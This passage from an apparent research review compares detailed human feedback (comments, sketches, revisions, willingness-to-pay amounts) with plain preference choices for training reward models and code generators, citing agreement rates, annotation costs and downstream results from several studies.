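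The researchers turned everything into preference pairs. For comments and sketches, Qwen2.5-Coder rewrote the code to address the feedback, and the new screen counted as better than the old one. Six researchers then chose the better screen in a sample of pairs without knowing where they came from:

| Method | Annotations | Agreement with the researchers | Equivalent error-free labels |
|---|---|---|---|
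| Choosing between screens | 1,063 | 49.2% | 0 |
| Comments | 152 | 57.3% | 3 |
| Sketches | 181 | 63.6% | 13 |
| Revisions | 64 | 76.1% | 17 |

The last column is a rough calculation added here to weigh the quantity of labels against their quality. When a label is right with probability a, detecting a weak tendency takes about 1 / (2a − 1)² times as many labels as it would with error-free labels. If agreement equals accuracy, each revision is worth about a quarter of a perfect label, and the choices are worth nothing. The figure for choices is sensitive to sampling error. If the 695 ratings were spread evenly over the methods, the true agreement could still be 56%, and 1,063 choices would then be worth about 15 perfect labels.

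The trained generators' results suggest that the choices were indeed poor. The researchers trained a reward model on each set of pairs, then used each reward model to train a copy of Qwen2.5-Coder with the same method. In 405 blind comparisons, the generator trained on sketches did best, and the one trained on revisions also beat the original. Training on comments brought no improvement, and the generator trained on choices came last, behind the original. The sketch-based reward model also improved two other generators.

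The experiment equalises time, starting model, loss and judge, but several decisions may have hurt the simple method. The researchers had already removed the worst screens, so designers often had to choose between two similar ones. Training ran for a fixed number of steps, and by the published settings, the reward model saw each revision about 25 times and each choice only once or twice. The judges were members of the research team. The researchers also did not train a generator on rewrites that Qwen2.5-Coder made without comments, so some of the benefit of sketches may come from the rewriting.

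### Conditions that favour detail

Whether detailed feedback outperforms coarse feedback at equal cost probably depends most on how noisy the coarse labels are. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat their choices between two answers after three days, and they picked the same answer 68% of the time. If errors are random and ties are ignored, each choice reflects a person's settled preference about 80% of the time, so a developer needs nearly three choices to match one without errors. Choices are less reliable when the answers are close in quality. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compares preferences for spoken and written answers, a single rating matched the panel's winner on 76–78% of prompts when an AI had rated the two answers far apart, but on only 49–52% when it had rated them close together. A cheap choice is therefore already fairly reliable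 when answers clearly differ, and detailed feedback has the best chance of outperforming it when they are similar in quality, because people may know what is wrong with an answer even when they cannot say which of two is better.

Detailed labels are not always more reliable. Kreutzer's annotators agreed less about markings (an alpha of 0.20) than about corrections (0.54). Detailed feedback also takes more skill, since revising a screen requires a designer, while almost anyone can choose between two screens. But in the designer experiment, even professionals' choices between screens agreed with the researchers' no better than chance. No equal-cost test has yet given the same tasks to skilled and unskilled annotators.

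Because of the credit assignment problem, marking where errors occur should help more in long outputs, but the evidence only loosely supports this. Location marks added little in Kreutzer's single sentences, and step labels added little in the short mathematical solutions of Uesato and colleagues, but no study has varied output length at a fixed cost. The faults also need to be in specific parts of the output. Designers who drew boxes on the screen tended to write remarks a model can act on, such as "make this text larger". Those who had only a text field more often commented on the whole screen, for instance that its information hierarchy was poor.

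Detailed feedback helps only if the training method can use it. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested two uses of the same annotations, so the annotation cost was equal. Annotators compared messages that AI agents had drafted, marked whether each leaked private information or omitted something relevant, and explained their judgments. One method trained a reward model on the preferences and leak labels. The other used an untrained judge that read all the annotations for the prompt, including the explanations, whenever it compared new messages. Across three generators, training with the reward model raised the share of messages with neither fault by 5 to 7 percentage points, while training with the judge raised it by 8 to 15.

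The reward model was trained without omission labels, because Tamber and colleagues considered them too sparse to learn from. Omission rates rose from 41–53% to 59–62% in generators trained against it, but stayed between 49% and 52% in those trained with the judge. The judge had the explanations, the omission labels and notes on the prompt it was scoring, so the experiment does not show which of these helped. Simple averaging can also waste the detail in a finer rating scale. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025) reports that a sophisticated way of combining people's ratings has almost no advantage over a simple average for yes-or-no feedback, but a growing one as the scale becomes finer.

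A developer can also add a little detail to every comparison. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. They prove that plain choices cannot always identify the best model, since a choice does not show whether correcting dangerous medical advice on one prompt matters more than polishing the style on two others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons narrow down the possible rewards more than corrections do, but only when people can compare behaviour from different starting points. Ordinary preference pairs lack this advantage because both answers respond to the same prompt.

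Whitfill and Slocum's five annotators reported that naming an amount took 6–10% longer than making a plain choice. The gap was much larger in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), where numerical answers took 1.4 to 3.6 times as long as comparisons in seven tasks. It may be smaller for amounts because annotators are still comparing two visible answers. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices, which is unsurprising because only the first was trained to predict amounts. Whitfill and Slocum also report better results on Arena-Hard. Naming amounts is worth the extra time only if it improves the generator more than collecting 10% more plain choices would.
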